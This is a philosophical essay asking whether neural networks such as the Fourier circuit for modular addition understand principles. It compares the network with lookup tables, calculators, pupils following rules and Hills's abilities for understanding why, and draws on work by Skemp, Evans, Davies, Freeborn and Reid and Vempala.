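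State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and keeping track of facts that change. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being shown a board or told the rules. Researchers could still read the state of all 64 squares from its internal values with near-perfect accuracy. When they changed the internal record of a disc, the model switched to moves that were legal on the altered board.

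Principled understanding, the highest level, connects facts through a rule that produces them all. Someone who has it no longer depends on remembered cases, because the rule also covers new ones. Beckmann and Queloz's chief example is the Fourier circuit. Before the late jump in accuracy, the network had many facts like 55 + 71 = 13 and little to connect them. Afterwards, one circuit produced all of them, along with the sums the network had never seen.

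### Does the circuit meet the conditions?

Beckmann and Queloz then claim that the circuit "functionally satisfies" the main conditions that philosophers have proposed for explanatory understanding, which is understanding why something is so. The word "functionally" matters because a system might produce the effects we expect from someone who meets a condition without meeting it.

One condition is that the system grasps explanatory connections, an idea that Beckmann and Queloz take from Kareem Khalifa and Michael Strevens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer some support for thinking that networks meet this condition. They argue that trained networks, which they call "proto-explainers", contain implicit explanations that researchers extract rather than invent. But these explanations are of the network's own behaviour.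 They explain why the network gave 13, not why 13 is right, which anyone who understands the sum can explain.

The reason a system gives an answer can be very different from the reason the answer is right, or nearly the same. A lookup table gives 13 because row 55, column 71 contains 13, which has nothing to do with why 13 is right. The Fourier circuit gives 13 because the angles for 55 and 71 add up to the angle for 13, which is very nearly why 13 is right. Like the test of whether one short proof covers every case, this comparison distinguishes the circuit from the table without relying on accuracy.

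Ayonrinde and Jaburi, citing Strevens and Khalifa, add that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. A textbook contains accurate explanations without grasping them, so the circuit could contain the right connections and still not meet this condition.

Another condition is truth, since a neat but false explanation doesn't give understanding. Beckmann and Queloz trace this condition to Jonathan Kvanvig and Christoph Kelp, and say the circuit meets it because it relies on the trigonometric identities, which are true. The circuit does rely on them, in that it would go wrong if its weights didn't approximate them. But philosophers usually apply the condition to what a person believes or accepts, and the network's weights contain particular cosines and products, with no statement of the identities that could be true or false.

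The circuit does best on unification. Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher held that science explains by reducing the number of separate facts we must accept without explanation. For Kitcher, this means using the same pattern of reasoning to derive many different facts, as Newton's laws cover both cannonballs and planets. The circuit derives all 12,769 facts in the table in the same way. One measure of unification is compression, or how short a description can be and still reproduce the facts. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that a zip file gives more understanding than the file it compresses.

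The condition of inferential ability comes from Alison Hills and Stephen Grimm. Beckmann and Queloz say the circuit shows this ability by getting unseen sums right. A calculator also gets unseen sums right, and Hills's own list of abilities is more demanding.

The argument for justification is that the circuit has a wide scope, the network uses it consistently, and weight decay amounts to a pursuit of simplicity. But the training program shrank the weights, and nothing in the network compared explanations and preferred the simpler one. The circuit has justification if that only requires the method to come from a reliable process, but not if it requires reasons.

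A cardboard dial would do about as well on this list. Suppose we mark the numbers 0 to 112 round the edges of a small disc and a larger one, and pin them together at the centre. To add 55 and 71, we turn the small disc until its 0 points to 55 on the large one, then read the answer, 13, on the large disc opposite the small disc's 71. The dial relies on a true fact about circles, covers every sum with one simple mechanism and never fails. It also embodies the principle that whole laps don't matter, and does so more directly than the Fourier circuit. A person has to turn the dial, but a motor and a keypad could do that instead, and nobody would think that adding them made the dial understand anything.

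### Rules without reasons

Some people are in much the same position as the dial. Many pupils learn to divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, so that 3/4 ÷ 2/5 becomes 3/4 × 5/2, which is 15/8. The rule works for every fraction except zero. A pupil can apply it perfectly for years without knowing why it works. (One whole contains five halves of 2/5, because five fifths divided by two fifths is 5/2. So three quarters of a whole contains three quarters as many.)

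This pupil meets the conditions about as well as the circuit does. Her rule is true, it covers infinitely many cases, she gets new ones right, and she has good grounds for trusting it. But she doesn't understand why the rule works, so meeting the conditions isn't enough for explanatory understanding.

In *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, the mathematics educator Richard Skemp (1976) describes two meanings that teachers and pupils give to the word "understanding". Relational understanding is knowing both what to do and why, and instrumental understanding is having a rule and being able to use it. Skemp had earlier called the second "rules without reasons" and hadn't regarded it as understanding, but he came to see that many pupils and teachers meant this by the word. In his example, a child who has missed a lesson learns that the area of a rectangle is its length times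 its breadth, and gets all the exercises right. If we told the child that he didn't understand, he would disagree, and by his own meaning of the word he would be correct.

The difference shows up when the question changes slightly. A student teacher asked a class for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards, and the pupils answered 300 square centimetres instead of 27,432, explaining that area is always in square centimetres. Another boy had learned to multiply decimals by ignoring the decimal points, multiplying, and then putting back as many decimal places as there were at the start. He used the same method for division and got 4.8 ÷ 0.6 = 0.08. Skemp didn't think the boy was stupid, because he was extending what he knew and had no way to tell where it stopped working.

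Skemp saw advantages in instrumental understanding. It is often easier to acquire, it gives pupils a page of right answers and some confidence, and it can be quicker and more reliable because it involves less knowledge. Even mathematicians who know the reasons often calculate this way. He argued for relational understanding partly because it adapts to new tasks and partly because it is easier to remember. A pupil who learns instrumentally needs separate formulas for the areas of triangles, parallelograms and trapeziums, while one who learns relationally sees how they all come from the rectangle.

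Skemp's argument connects with Kitcher's here. The rule "turn it upside down and multiply" unifies all divisions by fractions, but a pupil still has to accept the rule itself without explanation. Someone who knows why it works has connected it to what division is. The Fourier circuit likewise unifies the sums modulo 113, but the network contains nothing else to connect the circuit to.

The pupil's case also shows that "embodies a principle" is ambiguous in the argument for the network. If an algorithm embodies a principle whenever the principle is what makes it correct, the second premise is true of the circuit. But it is also true of the pupil's rule, and the third premise, that embodying a principle and applying it to new cases is grasping it, is false. If a system embodies a principle only if it has the principle itself available as a reason for its answers, the third premise is much more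 plausible, but the evidence about the circuit doesn't support the second.

### Four people who add modulo 113

To see what might be missing, we can compare four people who all get every sum right.

Tess has the table. Rita has a sheet with the cosine and sine of every number at five frequencies, and a card listing the Fourier circuit's steps. Each sum takes her 1,150 multiplications. Nobody has told her that the numbers on the sheet are positions on a circle. Clara pictures the circle and counts laps. Grace knows from group theory that each number corresponds to a rotation, and that adding two numbers corresponds to making one rotation after the other.

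| | Her reason why 55 + 71 is 13 | The same sum modulo 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Tess | The entry says 13 | Needs a new table of 12,996 entries |
| Rita | 13 has the highest total | Needs a new sheet of cosines and sines |
| Clara | 126 steps are one lap and 13 more | 12 |
| Grace | 126 and 13 differ by a multiple of 113 | 12 |

Rita is much closer to Clara than Tess is, since all of Rita's answers come from one set of numbers. Yet her own reason for answering 13 is no better than Tess's, because it explains how she picked 13 but not why 13 is right.

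Unlike Clara, Grace can explain why Rita's recipe works and why some frequencies fail when the modulus isn't prime. Clara may never have heard of a cosine, but she still understands why 55 + 71 is 13, so understanding the principle of modular addition doesn't require understanding every method that relies on it.

Rita is an imperfect stand-in for the network. She reads instructions and could have understood them, while the network has no instructions to read, since its weights are the method. A defender could say that Rita together with her sheet and card understands modular addition even if Rita alone doesn't. Philosophers have made the same reply to Searle about the man in the Chinese room. But Rita, the sheet and the card together still can't say what happens with 114 places, or explain, before anyone does the sum, why 56 + 70 must also give 13.

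### Do procedures lead to concepts?

Rita might work it out eventually. She could notice that 55 + 71 and 56 + 70 always lead to the same coordinates, and start to wonder why. Research on how children learn mathematics suggests this happens.

In *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge of Mathematics*, Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (1999) gave fourth and fifth graders problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. The answer is 9, but a child who thinks the equals sign means "write the total here" will put 12. The researchers tested how well the children understood that the two sides are equal and how well they could solve the problems. They then gave the children a short lesson on either that concept or a correct procedure, and tested them again. *Myths That Undermine Maths Teaching* (2022), from the Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian think tank, reports that both kinds of lesson improved both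 kinds of knowledge, though not quite equally.

Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star (2015), in *Not a One-Way Street*, reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that conceptual and procedural knowledge support each other. Researchers had mostly agreed that concepts help with procedures, but disputed whether procedures help with concepts.

These findings suggest that learning a rote procedure has some value, and that pupils who use a rule perfectly for years with no idea why it works may be less common than philosophers' examples imply. But they don't show that having the procedure is the same as having the concept, since the researchers had to measure the two separately to find that one helps the other. A child who practises a procedure also has other knowledge to relate it to, such as what "equal" means when two people share a cake, while the network that adds modulo 113 has only the sums.

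### Freeborn's fractured understanding

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) deliberately sets a lower bar for understanding. His definition could apply to people, machines or organisations, and he doesn't claim that it captures the everyday meaning of the word. A system has what he calls systematic understanding of a property of something if it contains an adequate model of that thing, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the thing, and the system can use the model to derive roughly correct predictions.

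Bridge principles specify what the parts of the model stand for. In the adding network, they include the rules that each number has its own token and that the highest-scoring output is the answer. Freeborn requires them to be in place before the system runs and to work automatically, so that an observer can't supply the understanding afterwards by choosing a convenient interpretation. An adequate model only has to be accurate enough for its purpose, which is a looser requirement than the truth condition that Beckmann and Queloz discuss.

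He trained his own small transformer on 60% of the sums modulo 113 and saw the usual late jump in accuracy. A few frequencies dominated the Fourier transform of its scores, as in Nanda's network. The right answer depends only on *a* + *b*, and he took the pattern to show that the network's scores follow the same symmetry. He concluded that the network is correct "for the right kind of reason".

That conclusion is stronger than this test alone can support, because the test examines only the network's scores, not its workings. A complete and correct lookup table would also give scores that depend only on *a* + *b*, although its waves would be spread evenly over all frequencies. Nanda's ablations are better evidence of why the network gives its answers. Freeborn also notes that much of the success depends on the tokens, the output rule and the fixed modulus, and that nothing suggests the network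 has a general grasp of arithmetic.

Freeborn calls the understanding that most deep learning systems have fractured because it falls short of an ideal that scientists have often favoured. Under that ideal, understanding is symbolic, so that other people can inspect and criticise it, reductive, so that it derives the facts from something more basic, and unifying. Trained networks tend to use internal variables that don't match the natural ones, and to rely on a patchwork of rules that each work in one region.

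One of his examples is a network that predicts where Mars will appear, trained on observations by the astronomer Tycho Brahe. A plain version drew smooth curves through the recorded positions and captured some real regularities, but did not represent an orbit. Another version could only adjust the size, shape and timing of an elliptical orbit. Its estimate of the eccentricity, which measures how far the orbit departs from a circle, was about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. But Freeborn had built in the ellipse, so much of the credit belongs to Kepler, who discovered that Mars's orbit is elliptical.

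Large language models often add ordinary numbers in a patchwork way too. Beckmann and Queloz describe how one version of Claude adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimates the total at about 92, another computes that it ends in 95, and another that its last digit is 5. Together these give the right answer, 95.

Freeborn thinks patchworks are common because a flexible network has room for them, because training moves by small improvements and tends to reach them first, and because little pushes the network to reorganise once they work well enough. In modular addition, weight decay did push it to reorganise. Before the jump, the network's getting one sum right was little evidence that it would get others right. Afterwards it was much better evidence, because the network used one algorithm for all of them. Freeborn takes this test of unity from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a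 theory "monstrous" if its parts don't support one another. By that test, the Fourier circuit is one of the least fractured things a network has learned.

The network meets Freeborn's definition of understanding, but so does the calculator. The calculator has a working model of addition, its keys and display have fixed meanings, and it derives its answers instead of memorising sums. Rita and her sheet also meet the definition. Freeborn can accept this, since he says that understanding comes in degrees and that his definition is thin. But the definition doesn't much help someone who wants to say that the network grasps a principle and the calculator doesn't.

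### Is asking why asking for a second principle?

A defender of the network can object that the demand for reasons is unfair. On this view, the network grasps the principle that produces the sums. The explanation of why that principle holds is a second principle, about the first, and failing to grasp it doesn't show that the network fails to grasp the first.

Freeborn's account of the history of astronomy supports the objection. Brahe recorded where the planets were. Kepler derived their positions from elliptical orbits, but he couldn't say why the orbits were ellipses. Newton derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, but couldn't say why it weakened that way. Gauss could explain this by picturing a field spreading out evenly from a point in three dimensions. Each understood more than the one before, but Kepler still understood something about orbits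 without Newton's law. Nobody could grasp any principle if doing so always required grasping the reason for it.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands that the network know any group theory, since Clara grasps the principle without knowing group theory. It is less convincing for the pupil who divides fractions, because we have to say what her first principle is. If it is the instruction to turn the fraction upside down and multiply, she grasps it only in the sense that she can follow it, and a calculator can do that too. If it is the fact that explains her answers, that 2/5 goes into one whole 5/2 times, then asking her why is asking for the first principle, and she doesn't have it. Kepler's ellipse was a claim about the orbit of Mars, not an instruction of this kind, and it explained why Mars appeared where it did.

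The same choice arises for the network. It adds angles and picks the nearest candidate, and the fact that whole laps make no difference explains its answers. This fact is true of the circle in the network's weights, and the circuit would fail without it. But no part of the network represents 126 steps and 13 steps separately and then treats them as equal. Both land on the same point of the circle, and the network never receives an input for which they don't.

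A defender might compare this with Freeborn's physicist who catches a ball. She doesn't solve Newton's equations as it flies, but her brain tracks its path well enough to put her hand in the right place. Freeborn counts this as real, though tacit, understanding of how the ball moves. But a dog can catch the same ball, so if the physicist grasps the law of motion and the dog doesn't, it must be because of something other than the catch.

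## Tacit knowledge: following a rule without grasping it

Unlike a falling stone, the dog that catches a ball has a brain that tracks the ball and uses that information to steer. Many philosophers think much human skill, especially speech, works this way. On their view, a skilled person can have tacit knowledge of a rule that shapes what she does, even though she couldn't state the rule and may never have thought of it. Someone who takes this view of the network can agree that it adds by a general rule but deny that it grasps the principle.

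### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that the rule guides. He imagined two systems of English grammar, one modelled on Latin and one more modern, that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the Latin-style grammar, boys at another learn it from the modern one, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, but each guides only the boys who learned it. For Quine, a rule guides someone only if he knows the rule and can state it.

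By this standard, no rule guides the adding network, because it can't state anything. But saying only that the network fits the rule for addition modulo 113 is too weak, since a full lookup table fits that rule too.

The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers placed native speakers somewhere between merely conforming to a rule and knowing it explicitly. They held that speakers unconsciously follow one particular grammar, and that a rival grammar is wrong about those speakers even if it allows all the same sentences. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what would count as evidence for it. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. He argued that asking native speakers which is right won't help, because we don't yet know what our question means. The evidence would have to come from something speakers do besides accepting or rejecting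 sentences.

In the 1950s, Wilfrid Sellars described a middle case, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. One of his examples was the dance of a bee returning from a clover field. The bee makes each turn because the turn belongs to the dance, but it doesn't have the dance in mind. Evolution favoured bees whose nervous systems produced the whole pattern. Training shaped the network's weights in a roughly similar way, by favouring weights that gave right answers. But training also shaped the weights of networks that only memorised, so having been trained doesn't show whether a network has one rule inside it or thousands of separate answers.

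### A hundred sentences

In 1981 Gareth Evans gave an example of what the evidence could be, which Wright (1986) describes in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* A language has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are a hundred sentences. One name might refer to John, and one predicate might mean "is bald".

Two theories can describe what a speaker of this language knows. A list theory has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. A word theory has 21 axioms: one for each name, one for each predicate, and a rule that a sentence is true if the predicate applies to whatever the name refers to. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so we can't choose between them by testing a speaker on one sentence after another.

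Evans treated the theories as claims about causes. If the list theory is true of a speaker, she has a hundred separate internal states, each responsible for her understanding of one sentence. If the word theory is true of her, she has twenty, one for each word. Two of them combine to explain how she understands any given sentence, and each helps to explain how she understands ten. (Wright points out the oddity that the rule of combination gets no state of its own.) The two speakers would then differ in what they learn and lose together:

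| | List theory | Word theory |
|---|---|---|
| She knows all the words and hears a new sentence | She has to learn it separately | She understands it |
| She loses one state | She loses one sentence | She loses ten sentences |
| She loses two states, for a name and a predicate | She loses two sentences | She loses 19 sentences |

Evans thought that a good enough theory of the brain would settle which description is right, but that even without one, patterns of learning and loss would be strong evidence.

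Martin Davies turned this into a general condition, which Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies to modern networks. When several input-output pairs follow a common pattern, Davies asks whether a single mechanism, a "causal common factor", accounts for them all. If it does, changing that mechanism should change all those outputs, whereas in a system that has memorised each case separately, changing one case should leave the others alone.

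### Damaging a table and damaging a circuit

A lookup table for addition modulo 113 behaves like the speaker in the list theory. Erasing the entry for 55 + 71 leaves the other entries intact, even the one for 71 + 55.

In the Fourier circuit, each frequency contributes to the scores for every sum. If the five frequencies in Nanda's network count equally, the right answer scores about 2.4 higher than the next-best candidate. Without frequency 14, this lead falls to about 1.5 in all 12,769 sums, because a candidate's score depends only on how far it is from the right answer. This fits the ablations on the real network, where removing any one of the five frequencies hurt performance. Removing one frequency may cause few wrong answers, as Rangamani found with a different network, but it reduces the lead on every sum.

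So the circuit passes Davies's test. His test is related to causal abstraction, but it requires only a shared mechanism, not a match for every step of an algorithm.

Shared losses can be misleading, though. Every sum that contains 55 depends on the same list of 128 values, so damage to that list could spoil all 225 of those sums, even in a network that had memorised its answers. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a similar problem that Davies invented for Evans's test. A speaker stores the meanings of the hundred sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells working, and when a supply fails, a whole group of cells stops. She loses sentences in just the groups that the word theory predicts, although the list theory is true of her.

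Davies therefore added a test of revision. Suppose the name for John comes to refer to someone else. A speaker with a state for that name needs only one change to update her understanding of all ten sentences that contain it. The speaker with the grid has to correct ten cells. The nutrients don't correct them, because they keep a cell working whatever it contains.

The Fourier algorithm would pass this test too. If we moved the point for *a* + *b* one place further round every circle, every answer would go up by one. To make the same change in a table, we would have to rewrite all 12,769 entries. This prediction follows from the algorithm, but the ablations didn't test it, because they removed frequencies without revising them.

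*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that revision solves the problem. Someone might invent an equivalent of the nutrients that happens to produce the right pattern of revisions, and Davies has no full account of what makes a process depend on information and not just on physical causes.

Wright has a different objection. A list of the hundred meanings, together with the hypothesis that one brain state plays a part in every sentence about John, would predict the same losses as the word theory, so the losses don't give us a reason to say that the speaker has states with meanings for single words. Similarly, a list of all the sums, plus a description of which parts of the network affect which answers, would predict the results of the ablations without mentioning angles. Angles do belong in the explanation, because they account for the particular numbers in the weights, and a bare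 list of parts would not. But that shows only that researchers need the idea of an angle to explain the network, not that anything in the network is about angles.

### Could a network have tacit knowledge at all?

Davies thought that neural networks could not have tacit knowledge. He required a system's inputs to share a physical property that activates the common mechanism. In the networks he had in mind, the pattern of activity for "coffee" would differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases would share no such property.

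Budding argues that this condition is too strict for language models. These models represent words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, which may be enough for the same mechanism to process them. Her evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to differently worded questions about the tower and mostly left other facts unchanged.

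Budding treats this as preliminary evidence. Some edits failed to carry over, and some affected unrelated facts. Researchers who repeated the work found that edits in other parts of the model worked about as well, so the method Meng's team used to locate a fact may not identify the mechanism that produces the answers.

The adding network meets Davies's strict condition more easily. The number 55 enters every sum in the same form, and all the numbers share the same five circles, which allows one mechanism to process them all.

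If we credit the network with tacit knowledge of adding angles on these grounds, we have to credit a pocket calculator with tacit knowledge of carrying in the same sense. If we break the part that carries digits, the calculator gets 17 + 25 and every other sum that needs a carry wrong, but it still gets 12 + 34 right.

### The rat and the poison

Evans did not think tacit knowledge was a kind of belief. Wright explains why with the example of a rat that has fallen ill after eating a certain food and now avoids it. We might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. But a person who believes this might avoid the food, keep it from her family, feed it to them if she wants them dead, or eat a little more each day to build up a resistance. What she does depends on what else she believes and wants, so a belief is, in Evans's phrase, "at the service of many distinct projects" (quoted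 in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*). The rat's state only keeps it away from the food.

Wright says we would have a reason to change our minds and credit the rat with a belief if it moved the food to a rival's feeding place, kept its young away from the food and put some in the experimenter's tea.

The states in Evans's word theory are more like the rat's. A speaker can use her knowledge of what a whole sentence means to lie, to agree or to keep quiet, but her state for the name "John" helps her only to speak and understand sentences that contain it. Wright adds that it is hard to imagine what else she might do with that state if she wanted different things. Evans also held that a speaker needs none of the concepts we use to describe such a state. Similarly, we can describe the Fourier circuit with cosines without supposing that the network has the concept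 of a cosine.

A child who sees that whole laps make no difference can use this to rig a counting-out rhyme. With 16 beats and five children, the last beat falls on the same child as the first, because 16 beats are three laps and one more. She can therefore start with whoever she wants chosen, whether herself or her brother. She could also keep the trick secret, or mislead a rival about it. The network's circuit, by contrast, produces answers to sums modulo 113, and the network has no wishes that could lead it to use the circuit for anything else.

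This shows at most that the network's rule is not a belief. To conclude that the network doesn't grasp the principle, we also have to assume that grasping requires something similar to belief. Grammar gives us a good reason to accept that assumption. If tacit knowledge of a rule were enough for grasping it, every five-year-old would grasp the rules of grammar that linguists have spent decades trying to write down.

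Some philosophers would go further and deny that tacit knowledge is knowledge. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* takes this view because a tacit state has no connection with the speaker's reasons or concepts. Budding leaves the question open and uses the term mainly because others already do.

### Is isolation a matter of degree?

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1978) uses the term "subdoxastic" ("below belief") for states that help to produce beliefs without being beliefs. He says they lack two features of beliefs. We can usually bring a belief to mind and report it, and we can combine it with almost any other belief to reach new conclusions.

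Stich illustrates the second mark with a rule of grammar. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe the rule, you will probably conclude that he is mistaken. But if your brain only stores the rule and uses it to process sentences, you won't draw that conclusion.

Another of his examples is an experiment in which men looked at two photographs of a girl, identical except that her pupils had been enlarged in one. The men regularly found her more attractive in that one but could not say why. Something in each man registered the size of her pupils. Yet if he also noticed that her earlobes were larger, he would be unlikely to conclude that several of her features had changed.

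One can reply that isolation comes in degrees. Stich's wording allows for this, since he says that subdoxastic states are "largely" isolated and have a "comparatively limited" range of links to beliefs. He also accepts that some of the men might have noticed the pupils if asked about them.

Ordinary knowledge can also have few uses. The philosopher John Campbell gave the example of knowing the plot of *Bleak House*. Wright answers that even this knowledge can serve many purposes as a person's other beliefs and desires change, such as passing an exam or spoiling the ending for a friend. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* challenges the contrast on different grounds, arguing that the states we can put into words and those we can't both meet standards such as Stich's imperfectly, so both are equally good candidates for belief.

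The reply is right that there is no sharp line between an isolated rule and a belief. That matters for larger networks, where several tasks can share a circuit. It does little to support the claim that the adding network grasps a principle, because that network's rule is at the isolated end of the range. In a person, a tacit rule sits alongside thousands of beliefs that it could in principle come to influence. The adding network has no beliefs, and its circuit has only one use. A pocket calculator's adding circuit has at least two uses, since calculators typically multiply by repeated adding.

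## Understanding as a set of abilities

Some philosophers would say that neither the adding network nor the calculator can do enough with its rule to count as understanding it. On their accounts, understanding why something is so consists of abilities such as explaining it, reasoning from it and applying it to similar cases. A machine can qualify more easily on these accounts than on most, because we can find out what it can do without first deciding whether it is conscious.

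### Hills's six abilities

The usual example in this debate comes from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down because of faulty wiring, and the owner tells his young daughter the cause. She now knows why the house burned down, because someone reliable has told her. But she has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so she couldn't say what would have prevented this one. Most philosophers agree that her father understands why the house burned down and that she either doesn't or understands it much less than he does.

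Alison Hills, in her 2016 paper *Understanding Why*, explains the difference as one of cognitive control. The father grasps how the fire is related to its cause, and for Hills this means that he can use the relationship in his thinking when he chooses to. If *p* is a fact and *q* is the reason for it, someone who understands why *p* can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*
2. explain why *p* in her own words
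3. conclude that *p* from the information that *q*
4. conclude that *p′* from the information that *q′*, where these are similar to *p* and *q* but not the same
5. supply the reason *q* when given *p*
6. supply the reason *q′* when given *p′*

For our sum, *p* is that 55 + 71 gives 13 modulo 113, and *q* is that 126 steps make one lap of 113 and 13 more. In a similar case, 56 + 71 gives 14 because 127 steps make one lap and 14 more.

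Hills argues that knowledge alone doesn't guarantee these abilities. Someone might know that Tibbles is a mammal because she is a cat, having read it in a book, without being able to draw the connection on their own.

Parts of the account make it easier for a machine to qualify. Hills says that to draw a conclusion from a reason, you must correctly believe the reason, but you don't have to be aware of it or think of it as your reason. She also considers the objection that someone without language could still understand things. If that is right, the adding network's inability to follow or give explanations in words shouldn't count against it.

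### Intelligibility and manipulation

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt proposes a related test, on which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. For example, according to the kinetic theory, a gas consists of moving molecules. Someone who finds the theory intelligible can see without equations that heating a sealed container of gas will make the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. According to the notes for his interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, this kind of understanding doesn't depend on subjective awareness or on truth.

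Clara, who pictures the numbers on a circle and counts laps, passes de Regt's test for modular addition. She can see that adding 112 always takes her back one place, because 112 is one step short of a lap. The network also gets 39 for 40 + 112 and 86 for 87 + 112, but it calculates each answer exactly, and nothing in it represents the general consequence.

Wilkenfeld (2013) gives a third account in *Understanding as representation manipulability*. He observes that understanding something has to do with being able to manipulate it. Since understanding is mental, the manipulation need only take place in the mind. He concludes that to understand something is to have a representation of it that one can manipulate in useful ways. He means this to cover events, people and works of art as well as theories.

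Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, later argued that we should judge someone's understanding both by how accurately it represents the world and by what it enables the person to do. An engineer can do a great deal with Newton's physics, although it is not quite true. The Fourier circuit, by contrast, did well on the conditions about truth and unification that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, which mostly concern accuracy, but it can do very little.

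### Scoring four systems

We can apply Hills's list to a lookup table, a calculator, the Fourier network and a large language model. We assume the calculator adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so that all four systems can do the same sums.

| Ability | Lookup table | Calculator | Fourier network | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | No | No | No | Yes |
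| Explain in its own words | No | No | No | Yes |
| Conclude 13 from the reason | No, it reads an entry | Partly, it goes from 126 to 13 | Partly, it uses the angle for 13 | Yes |
| Do so for a similar sum | No, it reads another entry | Partly | Partly, for the same modulus | Yes |
| Supply the reason for 13 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Do so for a similar sum | No | No | No | Yes |

The network and the calculator score the same. Unlike the table, each reaches 13 through a state related to why 13 is right. But neither is given the reason as information, and if Hills's requirement of belief is strict, both fail here too. The calculator arguably comes closer, because it produces 126 and then subtracts 113, whereas the network never represents 126 as distinct from 13. Dropping any requirement to use words doesn't help either system much, because neither can give a reason in any other form.

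The scores count against the third premise of the case for the network, which is that embodying a principle and applying it to new cases amounts to grasping it. Applying a principle to new cases corresponds to at most the fourth ability on Hills's list.

They also reverse the ranking that the internal evidence suggested. The Fourier circuit is Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding, but it fails most of the list. A current language model can do everything on the list for a sum this simple, although it may add by a patchwork of methods, as a version of Claude did when it added 36 and 59. Hills asks for an explanation of why the answer is right, so a model can pass even if its explanation doesn't describe how it got the answer.

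Abilities that usually go together in people may also be separate in a language model. A student who explains a method well can usually apply it and notice when it goes wrong. Queloz and Beckmann argue that we can't safely infer the same of language models, because their answers come from many mechanisms of uneven quality. They compare a model to a jury with a new panel every day, in which each panel leaves notes for the next. The verdict may be right even though no juror ever understood the whole case. Each "yes" in the last column therefore needs its own evidence.

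### Harder questions about the same sums

Other questions about sums modulo 113 distinguish someone who understands the sums from a system that only computes them. The network's design determines how it would do on these questions, so no experiment is needed.

Suppose we ask what we must add to 55 to get 13. Clara counts 58 steps from 55 to the end of the lap and 13 more, which makes 71. The network can't take this question as input, because it accepts only two numbers to add. A person could get the answer by entering 13 + 58, but she would have to know that going back 55 places is the same as going forward 58. Or she could run all 113 sums that begin with 55 and look for the one that gives 13. That would work just as well with the table, and in both cases the person has the ability to solve the problem, not the network or the table.

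The network is close to having this ability. To find the missing number, it would need to subtract the angle for 55 from the angle for 13. The identities for subtracting angles differ from those for adding them only in their signs. But the signs are fixed in the weights, so the network can't change them to suit the question.

We could also ask whether 55 + 71 = 14 is correct. If the five frequencies count equally, the network gives 13 a score of 5 and 14 a score of about −2, so its scores are enough to tell that 14 is wrong. But the network never receives a proposed answer to check, so a person has to compare the scores.

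Finally, suppose we change the modulus to 114. Clara answers 12, but the network still outputs 13 because its weights fix the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Nanda's team had to train new networks for other moduli. The calculator is easier to adapt if its program stores the modulus as a number, because we need to change only that number.

### Turning the accounts into tests

Reid and Vempala (2024), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, turned Wilkenfeld's idea into a test of how well a person or a language model understands an algorithm. By their definition, someone knows an algorithm if she has a representation of it in long-term memory, and understands it to the extent that she can manipulate that representation to answer questions.

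One of their two algorithms was Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. We divide the larger number by the smaller and keep the remainder, then divide the smaller number by that remainder, and so on. Starting from 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, and the last one before 0, which is 3, is the answer. Their scale has five levels:

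| Level | What it requires | Example for Euclid's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Getting easy cases right | Find the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Showing every step | Do the same for 462 and 948, with working |
| 3. Representation | Giving instructions that work for any input | Write a program |
| 4. Exemplification or explanation | Finding a case with a given property, or explaining the method to a particular audience | Find the number below 55 that takes the most steps when paired with 55 |
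| 5. Extrapolation or counterfactual reasoning | Saying what happens if the method or the input changes | Does doubling the larger number always mean more divisions? |

The answer to the level 4 example is 34. The answer at level 5 is no, since 3 and 2 take two divisions but 6 and 2 take only one.

Reid and Vempala point out that a hard-coded script could reach the first three levels. Only the last two concern why the algorithm works. On this scale, the Fourier network is at level 1 for modular addition, since it can't describe its steps.

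Their other algorithm was the Ford-Fulkerson method, which finds how much can flow through a network of links with limited capacity. It repeatedly looks for a route with spare capacity and sends more along it. They gave 34 students questions on one algorithm or the other, and analysed the answers of the 23 who said they understood the algorithm and completed at least half the questions. They also gave the questions, along with randomised versions, to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

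The students' scores fell with each level. The ten doctoral students did better than the undergraduates on levels 4 and 5, but the differences on the lower levels were not statistically significant. We'd expect this if the scale measures depth of understanding. GPT-4 and GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 on every question. GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students but did worse at level 5.

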